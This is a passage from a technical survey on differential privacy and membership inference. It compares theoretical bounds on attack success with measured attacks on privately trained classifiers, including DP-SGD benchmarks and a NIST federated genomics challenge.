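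$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

With δ = 0, the greatest possible advantage is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2 and above 0.999 at ε = 8. On a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, attack accuracy is therefore at most 52.5%, 73%, 88% and 99.97%, respectively. Raising δ to 10⁻⁵ does not change these rounded figures. The bounds hold regardless of the attacker's computing power.

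No formula that uses ε alone can give a tighter bound, because randomised response reaches this one. In the two-coin version, where $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, an attacker who believes every reported "yes" has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, for an advantage of 0.5. The bound is the same, (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) confirms that the formula is also tight when δ > 0.

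Older papers often use weaker formulas. Yeom and colleagues proved a limit of $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which reaches 1 at ε ≈ 0.69 and is useless above that. Jayaraman and colleagues add that it does not hold when δ is above zero, which rules out DP-SGD. *That which we call private* (2019) improved the limit to $1 - e^{-\varepsilon} + \delta e^{-\varepsilon}$, or 0.63 at ε = 1, using only the inequality for TPR. At ε = 0.5, these two limits are 0.65 and 0.39, while the stronger formula gives 0.24. When an older experiment finds its attack far below "the theoretical bound", part of the gap may come from a loose formula.

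Humphries and colleagues prove their limit for neighbouring datasets that differ by replacing one record, which matches a game where the training set always has $n$ records. Most software instead reports ε for adding or removing a record, and with that ε the same formula applies to an attacker who must decide whether a record was added to a fixed dataset. Converting from add/remove to replacement can double ε, which at ε = 1 would raise the limit from 0.46 to 0.76.

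### The whole trade-off curve

At ε = 8 the formula permits an almost perfect attack, but DP-SGD does not.

The trade-off function $f(\alpha)$ gives, for every α, the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach when its false positive rate (FPR) is at most α. An attacker who only guesses gets $1 - \alpha$, and a higher curve means better privacy. For a single (ε, δ) pair, the two inequalities above give two lower bounds on the false negative rate at an FPR of α, $1 - e^{\varepsilon}\alpha - \delta$ and $(1 - \alpha - \delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$. The pair's trade-off function is the larger of the two, or zero where both are negative.

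Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed using the curve itself as the privacy guarantee. A training run satisfies a family of (ε, δ) pairs, with a smaller δ for every larger ε. Each pair rules out some attacks, and the true curve must satisfy the limits set by all of them, so reporting only one pair leaves out the limits set by the others.

Gaussian differential privacy keeps the whole curve in one number, μ. An attacker draws one value from a normal distribution with variance 1 and has to say whether its mean is 0 or μ. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting a record is at least as hard as that. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the curve is

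$$G_{\mu}(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big).$$

The attacker's advantage is greatest when the threshold is halfway between the two means, at μ/2, where it equals $2\Phi(\mu/2) - 1$, or 0.38 when μ = 1.

When every step of DP-SGD uses the full dataset, each step has μ = 1/σ, because the noise's standard deviation is σ times the most that one record can change the sum of gradients. The squares of the μ's add across steps, so the earlier example of 100 full-data steps with σ = 20 has μ = √100/20 = 0.5. This limits the advantage to 0.20, whereas the ε of 2.5 that Rényi accounting gave for the same run limits it only to 0.85.

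With random batches the curve is no longer exactly Gaussian, but Dong and colleagues proved that, under suitable scaling, the combined curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one. Early users of this central limit theorem for privacy treated the limit as exact, which could understate the leakage. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, instead compute the actual curve numerically and find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve is never above it. This μ is a valid guarantee for a finite run.

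With this method, they obtained μ = 1.57 for the settings of a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.4% test accuracy, trained for 2,000 steps at σ = 9.4 and reported as (8, 10⁻⁵)-private. At this μ, no attack can have a TPR above 61% at an FPR of 10%. Someone who knew only the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ could rule out only TPRs above 99.95% at the same FPR.

The difference arises from how strong the attacker's evidence usually is. The likelihood ratio measures this strength as how many times more probable the observed result is with the record than without it. Under a Gaussian guarantee, the logarithm of this ratio for a member in the worst case is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. At μ = 1.57 the mean is about 1.2, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.4. A logarithm of 8 would be more than four standard deviations above the mean, and the pair (8, 10⁻⁵) describes only that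 far tail. Someone who knows only this pair has to allow for a procedure like randomised response, where the ratio is that extreme almost every time.

The next table compares the two readings for a Gaussian mechanism at δ = 10⁻⁵. The μ values come from Gomez and colleagues, and the other columns follow from the formulas above.

| ε | μ | Greatest advantage, from ε and δ | Greatest advantage, from μ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from ε and δ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, from μ |
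|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 99.97% | 26% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.9999 | 0.68 | 99.996% | 37% |

The Gaussian analysis gives a far less alarming bound, but at ε = 8 it still allows a worrying amount of membership inference. At an FPR of 0.1%, μ = 1.67 allows a TPR of up to about 8%. If 1% of the candidates are members, up to 44% of the people the attack flags could be members.

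Reporting μ also makes different runs comparable. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, and one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, so the run with the larger ε is more private. Gomez and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that μ describes DP-SGD well when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. They found that using μ in that range overstates the greatest advantage by at most two percentage points.

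Randomised response is poorly described by μ. The two-coin version needs μ = 1.35, which gives the correct maximum advantage of 0.5. But at an FPR of 1%, that μ allows a TPR of 16%, while the true limit is 3%. The better description is ε for local privacy based on randomised response.

### Choosing noise to limit an attack

Suppose a hospital wants no attacker to have an advantage above 0.2. The usual procedure is to convert this limit into an ε, which is 0.41 by the general formula, and then find the σ that gives that ε. But a Gaussian mechanism with an advantage of exactly 0.2 has μ = 0.51, and its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 2. The usual procedure therefore makes the hospital add far more noise than it needs to meet its limit.

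*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* uses a binary search to set the noise scale σ directly from a target attack limit, without first choosing ε. The trainer guesses σ, computes the run's trade-off curve with a numerical accountant, reads off the attack limit, and adjusts σ until the limit matches the target. In the paper's experiments, this cut the noise by up to half at the same attack limit. Test accuracy rose by up to 18 percentage points when the language model GPT-2 was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences.

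A cap on advantage only weakly limits the TPR at low FPRs, so *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* recommends capping the TPR at a fixed low FPR instead. Its experiments use FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%.

### A formula for noise, epochs and attack accuracy

The search needs an accountant, and an accountant can be slow. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, replace it with one line. Their version of DP-SGD uses every record exactly once per epoch (one pass through the data), at a randomly chosen step. Ordinary training code also uses each record once per epoch, whereas most privacy analyses assume that records enter each batch independently. With $M$ steps per epoch and $E$ epochs, the accuracy of any attack on the final model is at most

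$$\frac12 + \frac14\sqrt{\Big(1 + \frac{e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1}{M}\Big)^{E} - 1}.$$

The derivation starts with a single epoch and rescales the noise to standard deviation 1. Without the patient's record, the attacker in effect sees $M$ independent standard normal values, one per step. With the record, one of these values is shifted by $1/\sigma$, and the attacker doesn't know which. The likelihood ratio is therefore an average of $M$ independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$, so its variance is $(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)/M$. This variance is the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Each epoch draws new random steps, so one plus the variance multiplies from epoch to epoch. The attacker's advantage is at most half the square root of the total variance, and the attacker's edge over a coin flip is half the advantage.

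Take 100 steps per epoch, 50 epochs and σ = 2:

1. $e^{1/4} - 1$ is 0.284, and dividing by 100 gives 0.00284.
2. $1.00284^{50}$ is 1.152. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.152.
3. The square root of 0.152 is 0.390, and a quarter of that is 0.098.

With σ = 2, no attack can be right about membership more than about 60% of the time. The limit falls to 54.5% at σ = 4 and rises to 79% at σ = 1.

The formula overestimates the attack limit. Ertan and van Dijk also derive the exact limit for the pair of distributions in the derivation, as an integral that a computer evaluates in seconds. They show that over many steps the curve approaches Gaussian differential privacy with $\mu = \sqrt{(E/M)(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$. In the worked case μ is 0.377, which would put the limit near 57.5% instead of 60%, but this is an approximation and not a guarantee for a finite run.

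Four models were then trained with noise chosen to hold every attack to 55% accuracy. The formula gave 15% to 25% more noise than the exact calculation required, which lowered average test accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Meeting the 55% target lowered accuracy more. Even with the exact noise level, ResNet-18, a standard image network, averaged only about 41% test accuracy when trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. These runs had ε of about 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and that ε alone guarantees only that attack accuracy stays below 73%.

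### Attacks that reach the limit and attacks that do not

A limit on the success of all attacks may be much higher than any attack on a real classifier can reach. Ertan and van Dijk tested this by repeatedly training pairs of models that differed only in whether one target record was in the training data. The attacker saw one model at a time and had to decide whether that model had been trained on the target record.

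| Target model | σ | Limit from the formula | Exact limit | Measured attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 5.04 | 55.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Linear model | 3.99 | 56.4% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Linear model | 1.56 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18, mislabelled photo | 1.74 | 55.0% | 53.9% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-18, constructed image | 1.74 | 55.0% | 53.9% | 51.0% |

On the linear model, the attack's 55.2% is close to the exact limit, exceeding it by less than one standard error. On ResNet-18, the attack barely beats chance. For the mislabelled photo, a cat labelled as a deer, 150 trials produced 300 models, and the attack was right about 154 of them. It flagged 104 of the 150 models trained with the photo, but also 100 of the 150 trained without it.

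The linear model is a toy example designed to make the attack easy. The target record's gradient does not depend on the current weights, and the other records contribute nothing. The target therefore pushes the weights in one known direction once per epoch, and everything else in the final weights is noise. The attacker measures only how far the weights have moved in that direction. Because training can behave like this, no accountant that uses only $M$, $E$ and σ can safely give a lower limit.

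In ResNet-18 the gradient of the photo changes as the weights change, so its contributions don't simply add up. The attacker in this test also looked only at the final network's output on the photo, comparing the assigned label's score with the highest score of any other label. Adding the photo to the training data raised this measure in 97 of the 150 pairs of models, but the measure's standard deviation across trials was 62 times the average rise. The photo's effect is detectable when both models of a pair are compared, but with only one model it mostly disappears in the variation. The attack gave the same answer for both models in 146 of the 150 pairs.

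It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the network and how much from the attack. The attack's 95% confidence interval ends at 53.4%, below the exact limit of 53.9%, so this attack does fall short. It uses a single score with one threshold, chosen from seven candidates on eight pilot trials. Nobody knows the best possible attack on a network like this, whereas for the linear model there is a formula for it. The networks were also poor classifiers, with an average test accuracy of 37.8%.

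### What the limits take for granted

All the accuracy figures so far assume that the person is as likely to be a member as not. Other priors need a different formula, which *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives. If π is the prior probability that someone is a member, then after an attack with δ = 0 flags that person, the probability is at most

$$\Big(1 + e^{-\varepsilon}\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\Big)^{-1}.$$

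At π = 1%, this bound allows the attacker's posterior probability of membership to rise to 2.7% when ε = 1 and to 97% when ε = 8. The largest possible increase occurs at a prior of $1/(1 + e^{\varepsilon/2})$ rather than at 50%. For ε = 8, that is an increase from 1.8% to 98.2%.

The limits also apply to only one record, and a patient may have several. Under Gaussian differential privacy, μ grows in proportion to the number of records, as *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) notes. A μ of 0.5 for one hospital stay becomes 2.5 for a patient with five stays, which raises the greatest possible advantage from 0.20 to 0.79. For the closed-form bound, Ertan and van Dijk multiply the limit on advantage by the number of records, which is simpler but gives a looser limit.

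Correlated records are harder to protect, because one person's data can reveal something about another's. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) gives the example of twins whose data always agree. An attacker can learn about one twin from both records, so a guarantee of ε protects each twin only at 2ε. If all $n$ people in a database had perfectly correlated data, the guarantee could weaken to $n$ε. If the records are independent given what the attacker already knows, it stays at ε.

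Humphries and colleagues tested how correlation between records affects ordinary membership attacks on DP-SGD classifiers. In their game, the members all come from one group, such as one hospital, and the non-members come from other groups. In the most extreme version, they split US census records into two clusters of similar people, trained on one and drew the non-members from the other. Simple attacks were close to perfect at ε = 1 and above, although the bound on the attacker's advantage for independent records is 0.46 at ε = 1. In a milder version, a model trained only on women at ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about as much advantage as a model trained without privacy on equal numbers of men and women. The attacker's advantage rose less when the members were Texas hospital patients from one health region and the non-members came from the rest of the state.

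They stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, and their own measurements help to show why. In the experiment on gender, the classifier was about as accurate on new people drawn with the same gender balance as on its training members, especially at low ε. An attack that looks for low error would therefore flag those new people too. It detects that someone resembles the training group, which would remain true if that person's record were deleted. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) reviewed earlier papers that had made similar complaints about correlated data, and noted that the first work on differential privacy had already acknowledged the limitation. In its causal reading, the guarantee covers the effect of using a person's record, but not what others can infer from similar people. A patient of a hospital that treats only one disease may not find this distinction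 reassuring, because being recognised as a typical patient there does the same harm as being recognised as a member.

Correlation alone doesn't break the limit, though. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, show that the limit requires that the joint distribution of the members and the one non-member not depend on their order. Records can be strongly correlated, provided that nothing systematic separates those inside the training set from those outside. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, consider an attacker who knows a pool of $2n$ records, from which the trainer picked $n$ at random. They don't assume the records are independent, yet with δ = 0, attack accuracy is still at most $1/(1 + e^{-\varepsilon})$. A hospital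 that trains on a random half of its patients meets the condition, but one that trains on all of them does not if the attacker draws candidates from the whole city.

An attacker who doesn't know the other records can also be much weaker. Lowy and colleagues analysed the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list at random and favours options with low error. For some simulated pools, ε = 7.5 protected against this attacker as well as ε = 0.1 would, limiting attack accuracy to at most 52.5%. The benefit shrank as the records became more spread out, because a more varied pool is more likely to contain an outlier that is easy to spot.

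## Experiments on centrally private classifiers

Researchers train the same classifier at several values of ε, attack each version, and average the attack's success over a pool of ordinary records. This measures how much an actual attacker learns from an actual classifier, which the proved limits do not show.

### The first attacks on DP-SGD

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Membership Inference Attack against Differentially Private Deep Learning Model*, applied the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues to models trained with DP-SGD. They trained each target model on 15,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 or 17,500 handwritten digits from MNIST, and the attacker trained 34 or 50 shadow models on other images with the same settings. Half of the images in the attack's test pool were members, so guessing would be right half the time. The second column below gives the highest attack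 accuracy that ε alone allows.

| ε | Limit on attack accuracy | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack accuracy | MNIST test accuracy | MNIST attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 25.3% | 50.8% | 75.7% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 45.0% | 52.4% | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 98% | 60.7% | 56.3% | 90.6% | 58.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 68.1% | 58.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| No privacy | | 73.7% | 60–80%, depending on class | 97.0% | |

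Rahman and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD protected its training data only at an ε of 2 or less, where the classifier was poor, and that the classifier was moderately vulnerable once its accuracy became acceptable. The same figures allow a milder reading, since at ε = 8 the CIFAR-10 classifier kept 92% of its non-private accuracy and the attack still misjudged the membership of 42% of the images. The paper reports attack accuracy and a related average, but no TPR at a low FPR, so it is unknown whether the attacker could be confident about any individual image.

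### One classifier, several values of ε

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, covered a much wider range of ε, from 0.01 to 1,000. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network on 10,000 records from CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) or Purchase-100 (shopping histories sorted into 100 customer types). They ran a shadow-model attack and the loss attack of Yeom and colleagues on equal numbers of members and non-members.

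The next table shows their results with Rényi accounting. Accuracy loss is the share of the non-private classifier's test accuracy that the private one loses. The counts are how many of the 10,000 members the loss attack flagged at an FPR of 5%.

| ε | CIFAR-100, logistic regression: accuracy loss | Members flagged | Purchase-100, logistic regression: accuracy loss | Members flagged | CIFAR-100, neural network: accuracy loss | Members flagged |
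|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 122 | 87% | 23 | 94% | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 329 | 28% | 270 | 53% | 108 |
| 100 | 0% | 456 | 8% | 473 | 32% | 205 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 530 | 2% | 566 | 24% | 269 |
| No privacy | | 704 | | 716 | | 7,349 |

Jayaraman and Evans misleadingly describe these members as exposed. An attacker who flags people at random with an FPR of 5% also flags 5% of the members, or 500 people, so any count below 500 means the attack did no better than guessing at that setting. By this standard, only the non-private neural network was seriously vulnerable. It had memorised its training data, with 100% accuracy on training images and 16.8% on new ones.

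At ε = 1,000 the neural network still leaked membership information, though in a form the counts don't show. The membership advantage was 0.40 when the attack used its usual threshold, the average training loss. Carlini and colleagues later showed that the loss attack is often good at ruling people out as members but poor at identifying members, and that seems to be the case here.

Jayaraman and Evans mainly asked whether "relaxed" definitions of privacy, which allow a small δ and bound the total privacy loss over training steps more tightly, leak more than the strict definition. They computed the noise for each ε in four ways, from plain addition of the per-step losses to Rényi accounting. At ε = 10, logistic regression on CIFAR-100 lost 90% of its accuracy under plain addition, and the attack flagged no members. Under Rényi accounting it lost 9%, and the attack flagged 329. They concluded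 that the relaxations improve accuracy but reduce privacy.

Their own figures support a simpler explanation. Plain addition at ε = 500 gave an accuracy loss of 10% and 328 flagged members, practically the same as Rényi accounting at ε = 10, so the two classifiers must have had about the same noise. Both values of ε are valid upper limits on what such a classifier leaks, but 500 is a much looser one.

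Jayaraman and Evans found no setting that combined acceptable accuracy with meaningful privacy on these tasks. They also cautioned that their measurements give only a lower bound on leakage, because the measurements come from particular attacks and "Attacks only get better".

### Noise before, during and after training

Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020), in *Not one but many Tradeoffs*, compared adding noise to the training records before learning (much as local privacy does), to a neural network's gradients during training, and to the parameters of a finished naive Bayes classifier, a simple model built from the mean and spread of each feature in each class. Their datasets were CIFAR-100, shopping histories and Netflix film ratings. The attack flagged a record when the classifier was very confident about it.

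The classifiers began to beat guessing at ε above about 100 with noisy records, 1 with noisy gradients, and 0.1 with noisy parameters. On the 100-class data, naive Bayes with noisy parameters lost 73% of its accuracy at ε = 1 and 14% at ε = 10. Leakage generally started to rise at around the same noise level as accuracy did, which is discouraging for anyone seeking an ε that gives accuracy without leakage.

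The neural network with noisy gradients was an exception, with a membership advantage below 0.008 at every ε up to 1,000. Jayaraman and Evans had measured advantages of 0.28 and 0.40 at ε = 1,000 on CIFAR-100, with a network whose settings Zhao and colleagues copied. Zhao and colleagues' attack may explain part of the difference, since it ignored the record's true label. The privacy accounting may explain more. Zhao and colleagues used δ = 0, which requires more noise, and Jayaraman and Evans had found an advantage of only 0.03 under plain addition of privacy losses. A low leakage score at a given ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the accounting method.

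### Twelve private training methods

*DPMLBench* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the broadest comparison of this period, tested twelve private training methods on four network designs and four image sets, with ε from 0.2 to 1,000. The methods included DP-SGD, changes to activation functions and clipping rules, differentially private synthetic data, and teacher ensembles, in which models trained on separate parts of the data take a noisy vote on the labels used to train a new model. The attacker trained a neural network on the outputs of a shadow model.

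For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, the results were as follows.

| ε | Test accuracy | Black-box attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 59% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 0.53 |
| No privacy | 67% | 0.77 |

The accuracies here are 100% minus the "utility loss" reported in *DPMLBench*. The paper defines that loss as a share of the non-private accuracy, but its CIFAR-10 figures make sense only as error rates. For example, random guessing among the ten classes appears as a loss of about 90%.

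The row for ε = 1,000 is surprising because the attack lost about nine tenths of its edge over chance, even though that ε gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The classifier lost about five points of accuracy. Wei and colleagues attribute much of the protection to clipping, which applies even when there is hardly any noise. They also tried label differential privacy, which protects only a record's label. It lost less accuracy but was vulnerable to the attacks, as one would expect when the image is unprotected.

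### Why the measured leakage is so low

At ε = 4, the general formula allows an attack accuracy of up to 98%, but Wei and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.51. At least three things could explain this gap.

The attacks in the studies from 2018 to 2023 described above may be weak, as none was as strong as LiRA. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) compares three attacks on DP-SGD classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, scoring each by its empirical ε, the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success rates. A baseline attack that takes little compute gave 1.24, the paper's improved version gave 1.88, and LiRA gave 3.16. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they found 2.2%, 4.4% and 13.9% of the members, respectively, so the baseline missed most of the leakage that LiRA detected.

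Better attacks don't always help, however. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) ran LiRA and three other modern attacks, each with 64 shadow models, on DP-SGD classifiers with a noise multiplier of 1 and an ε of about 6 to 9. All four performed close to random guessing. For average records at that noise level, weak attacks do not seem to explain the low scores.

The data may also carry little risk. The guarantee has to cover the strangest record that anyone could add, but an ordinary photograph of a truck looks like thousands of others, so the classifier would be nearly the same without it. In *DPMLBench*, the black-box attack on MNIST classifiers trained without any privacy protection had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51, which is close to guessing, so no defence could have made a visible difference. Only attacks on individually chosen records can show whether the limit matters for anyone.

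Finally, the limit may be loose because the ε is. The runs of Rahman and colleagues can be checked roughly with the Gaussian approximation that Ertan and van Dijk give. The CIFAR-10 classifier reported at ε = 8 made 72 passes over 15,000 images, in batches of 2,000, with σ = 6. That is 7.5 steps per pass, so

$$\mu \approx \sqrt{\frac{72}{7.5}\left(e^{1/36} - 1\right)} \approx 0.52.$$

A Gaussian mechanism with this μ has an ε of about 2, not 8, and no attack on it can be right more than about 60% of the time. The measured attack accuracy was 58.3%, so most of the apparent gap between that and 99.97% came from the privacy accounting and from using ε alone when the whole trade-off curve was available.

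The same calculation also casts doubt on the measurements. For the MNIST classifier reported at ε = 4, it gives a limit of about 58% (including the noise that the trainer added when preprocessing the images), slightly below the measured 58.7%. An average-case attack should fall well short of a worst-case limit. The measured figure is also hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.50 on non-private MNIST classifiers. Either the published settings are incomplete or the attack scores are somewhat too high, and the 2018 numbers are a poor guide to DP-SGD today.

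### Better accuracy at the same ε

The pessimism of 2018 and 2019 rested partly on how inaccurate private classifiers were at the time, and this has changed a lot. In 2022 De and colleagues raised the accuracy of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, on held-out validation images, from 50.8% to 79.7% at the same ε. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, retested their changes one by one on other data. The changes were:

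- Larger batches. The noise in a step has the same size however many gradients the trainer sums, so a larger batch drowns out more of it. But each record then takes part in more steps, which costs privacy and requires a larger σ. The gain is biggest when σ is around 1 or below, and it fades once σ is well above that.
- Group normalisation in place of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each image's signals using the other images in the batch, which makes it impossible to limit one image's influence. Group normalisation uses only the image itself.
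- Several altered copies of each image. The trainer crops or flips the image in different ways and averages the gradients of the copies before clipping. They then count as one record, with no extra privacy cost.
- Weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each filter in the network, and a running average of the weights over the training steps. The average uses only weights that are already private, so it is free.

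With all of these, the published test accuracies for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 without public data are 56.4% at ε = 1, 65.9% at ε = 2, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8, according to *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026). Rahman and colleagues had reached 25.3% at ε = 1 and 68.1% at ε = 8. Some of the improvement comes from training on more images, since they had reserved most of CIFAR-10 for the attack.

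*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* also presents a new method with 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1, which would be a dramatic advance. But the paper acknowledges that DP-SGD's protections are strictly stronger, so ε = 1 does not mean the same level of privacy for both methods. Mokhtari and colleagues ask researchers to name the privacy accountant used for every result, because switching to a tighter one can look like progress.

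Accuracy is still much lower on harder tasks. At ε = 8 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists 32.4% accuracy for DP-SGD and 39.2% for the best method trained from scratch. Training a moderately sized network to an accuracy close to that of non-private training can leave ε too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. *Robust Privacy* (2026) ran DP-SGD with noise multipliers between 0.05 and 0.01 to compare it with another defence, and ε ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million.

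Public pre-training has helped most. The trainer first teaches the network general visual features on public images, without noise, and then uses the private records only to adapt it. Mokhtari and colleagues report 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network pre-trained on ImageNet. *DP-MicroAdam* reports about 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 83.6% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8 for networks pre-trained the same way. The ε in these results covers only the private records, so it doesn't protect the people in the public images.

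CIFAR-10 is a favorable test for this approach because its photographs resemble the public images used for pre-training. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore also tested it on two medical datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of retinal photographs that show the severity of an eye disease caused by diabetes. They scored the diagnoses by AUC, which here measures the classifier's accuracy rather than an attack's success. On the retinal images, a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then privately fine-tuned reached an AUC of 0.69 at ε = 1, 0.79 at ε = 3 and 0.81 at ε = 8. The same network reached 0.84 without privacy, and the best non-private result they list is 0.95.

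Larger batches helped on the X-rays in 80% of the experiments but not on the retinal images, probably because the retinal dataset is about a sixth of the size and larger batches left too few training steps. Extra copies of each image also helped only on the X-rays. The X-ray dataset has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, and ε is defined per image rather than per patient.

### The NIST genomics challenge

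In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers who ran the attack also divided the data and knew which records were members. In a 2025 challenge, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead trained the target models, supplied the attackers with data, and scored their guesses on records whose membership it kept secret. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026), written by one of the contestants, describes the attack that did best at two of the three privacy levels.

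The setting was federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their records. Four parties, called clients, each trained a network to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. The plants stand in for people, and the models had many more features than records, which makes memorisation more likely. Each client trained one version without differential privacy, one with DP-SGD at ε = 200 and one with DP-SGD at ε = 10, all for 100 passes over the data. Both private versions used δ = 10⁻⁵.

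The attacker was the server that coordinated training. It could query each client's network but not see the network's weights, and it colluded with one client, Client 4, whose records it knew. For each of 73 test records, it had to name the client that had trained on the record or answer that none had. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

De Carvalho Bertoli's attack combines several weak signals:

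1. For each client, the attacker trains seven standard membership attacks, from logistic regression to a neural network, on that client's outputs. Their training labels are poor. The organisers supplied a set of "relevant" records that might or might not be members, and the attacker treats them all as members. For Client 4, only 13 of the 23 really were.
2. Each record then gets eight numbers, namely the seven attacks' scores and the target's loss.
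3. A further classifier learns from Client 4's known members how to combine the eight numbers.
4. The attacker adjusts this classifier to each of the other clients, using records that certainly are not members.
5. The attacker assigns a record to a client only if that client's score is high and also at least 50% above the average for the three clients.

| | No privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
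| Combined attack, correct of 73 | 39 (53.4%) | 28 (38.4%) | 18 (24.7%) |
| Best other entry, correct of 73 | 22 (30.1%) | 21 (28.8%) | 20 (27.4%) |

Without privacy, the combined attack clearly outperformed the others. At ε = 200, its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, although 28 correct answers is noticeably more than the roughly 19 expected from guessing. At ε = 10, no attack did meaningfully better than guessing.

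De Carvalho Bertoli could measure the TPR only on Client 4, with 13 members and 103 non-members, because the membership of most test records stayed secret. With one false positive allowed, the combined attack found 6 of the 13 members without privacy, 4 at ε = 200 and none at ε = 10. A simplified version of LiRA, without shadow models, found 12 without privacy and none at either ε, so whether the network appeared to leak at ε = 200 depended on the attack.

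These counts are very small, so the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 13 is about 9% to 61%, and 0 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to 25%. The score at ε = 200 may also be somewhat too high, because the seven basic attacks had trained on Client 4's relevant records, all labelled as members, and these records included the 13 real members.

Privacy sharply reduced accuracy. De Carvalho Bertoli simulated the joint training separately, with 50 rounds and 1 to 20 local passes per round. The model reached about 93% accuracy without privacy, 80% to 85% at ε = 200, and 16% to 47% at ε = 10. Guessing among the four colours gives about 25%. Setting ε = 10 stopped the attacks but also kept the model from learning much. The challenge had no level between 10 and 200, where a workable compromise would have to be.

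## Experiments comparing local and central differential privacy

In nearly all the experiments so far, the trainer held the raw records and added noise during training. Under local differential privacy, the trainer gets only randomised records. A local ε can't be compared directly with a central one, so Bernau and colleagues trained the same classifiers both ways, attacked them, and compared the two methods on attack success and test accuracy. They concluded that the methods often protect training records about equally well at the same accuracy, even though the local ε is hundreds or thousands of times larger.

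The study went through several versions, which used different attacks and reported different numbers. *Comparing Local and Central Differential Privacy Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Bernau, Robl and colleagues, 2021) is the conference version, which Bernau extended in a 2022 thesis.

| Version | Attack | Attack score | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, January 2020 | Black-box | Precision and recall | Five datasets |
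| Revised preprint, 2020 | Black-box and white-box | AUC | Five datasets |
| Conference paper, 2021 | White-box | Average precision | Four datasets, without the graphs |
| Thesis, 2022 | White-box, also on federated learning | Average precision | Four datasets, with the graphs in an appendix |

### Datasets and noise

The five datasets were:

- Texas hospital stays, with 10,000 training records and 100 to 300 procedures to predict.
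- Purchases, with 600 yes/no features per shopper and 10 to 100 customer groups.
- Labeled Faces in the Wild, greyscale photographs of 250 × 250 pixels. The network, which had already learned from other faces, had to recognise the 20, 50 or 100 people with the most photographs.
- COLLAB, 5,000 graphs that each show the collaborations around one researcher. The network had to name the researcher's field of physics.
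- Skewed Purchases, artificial shopping records whose training and test sets deliberately follow different distributions.

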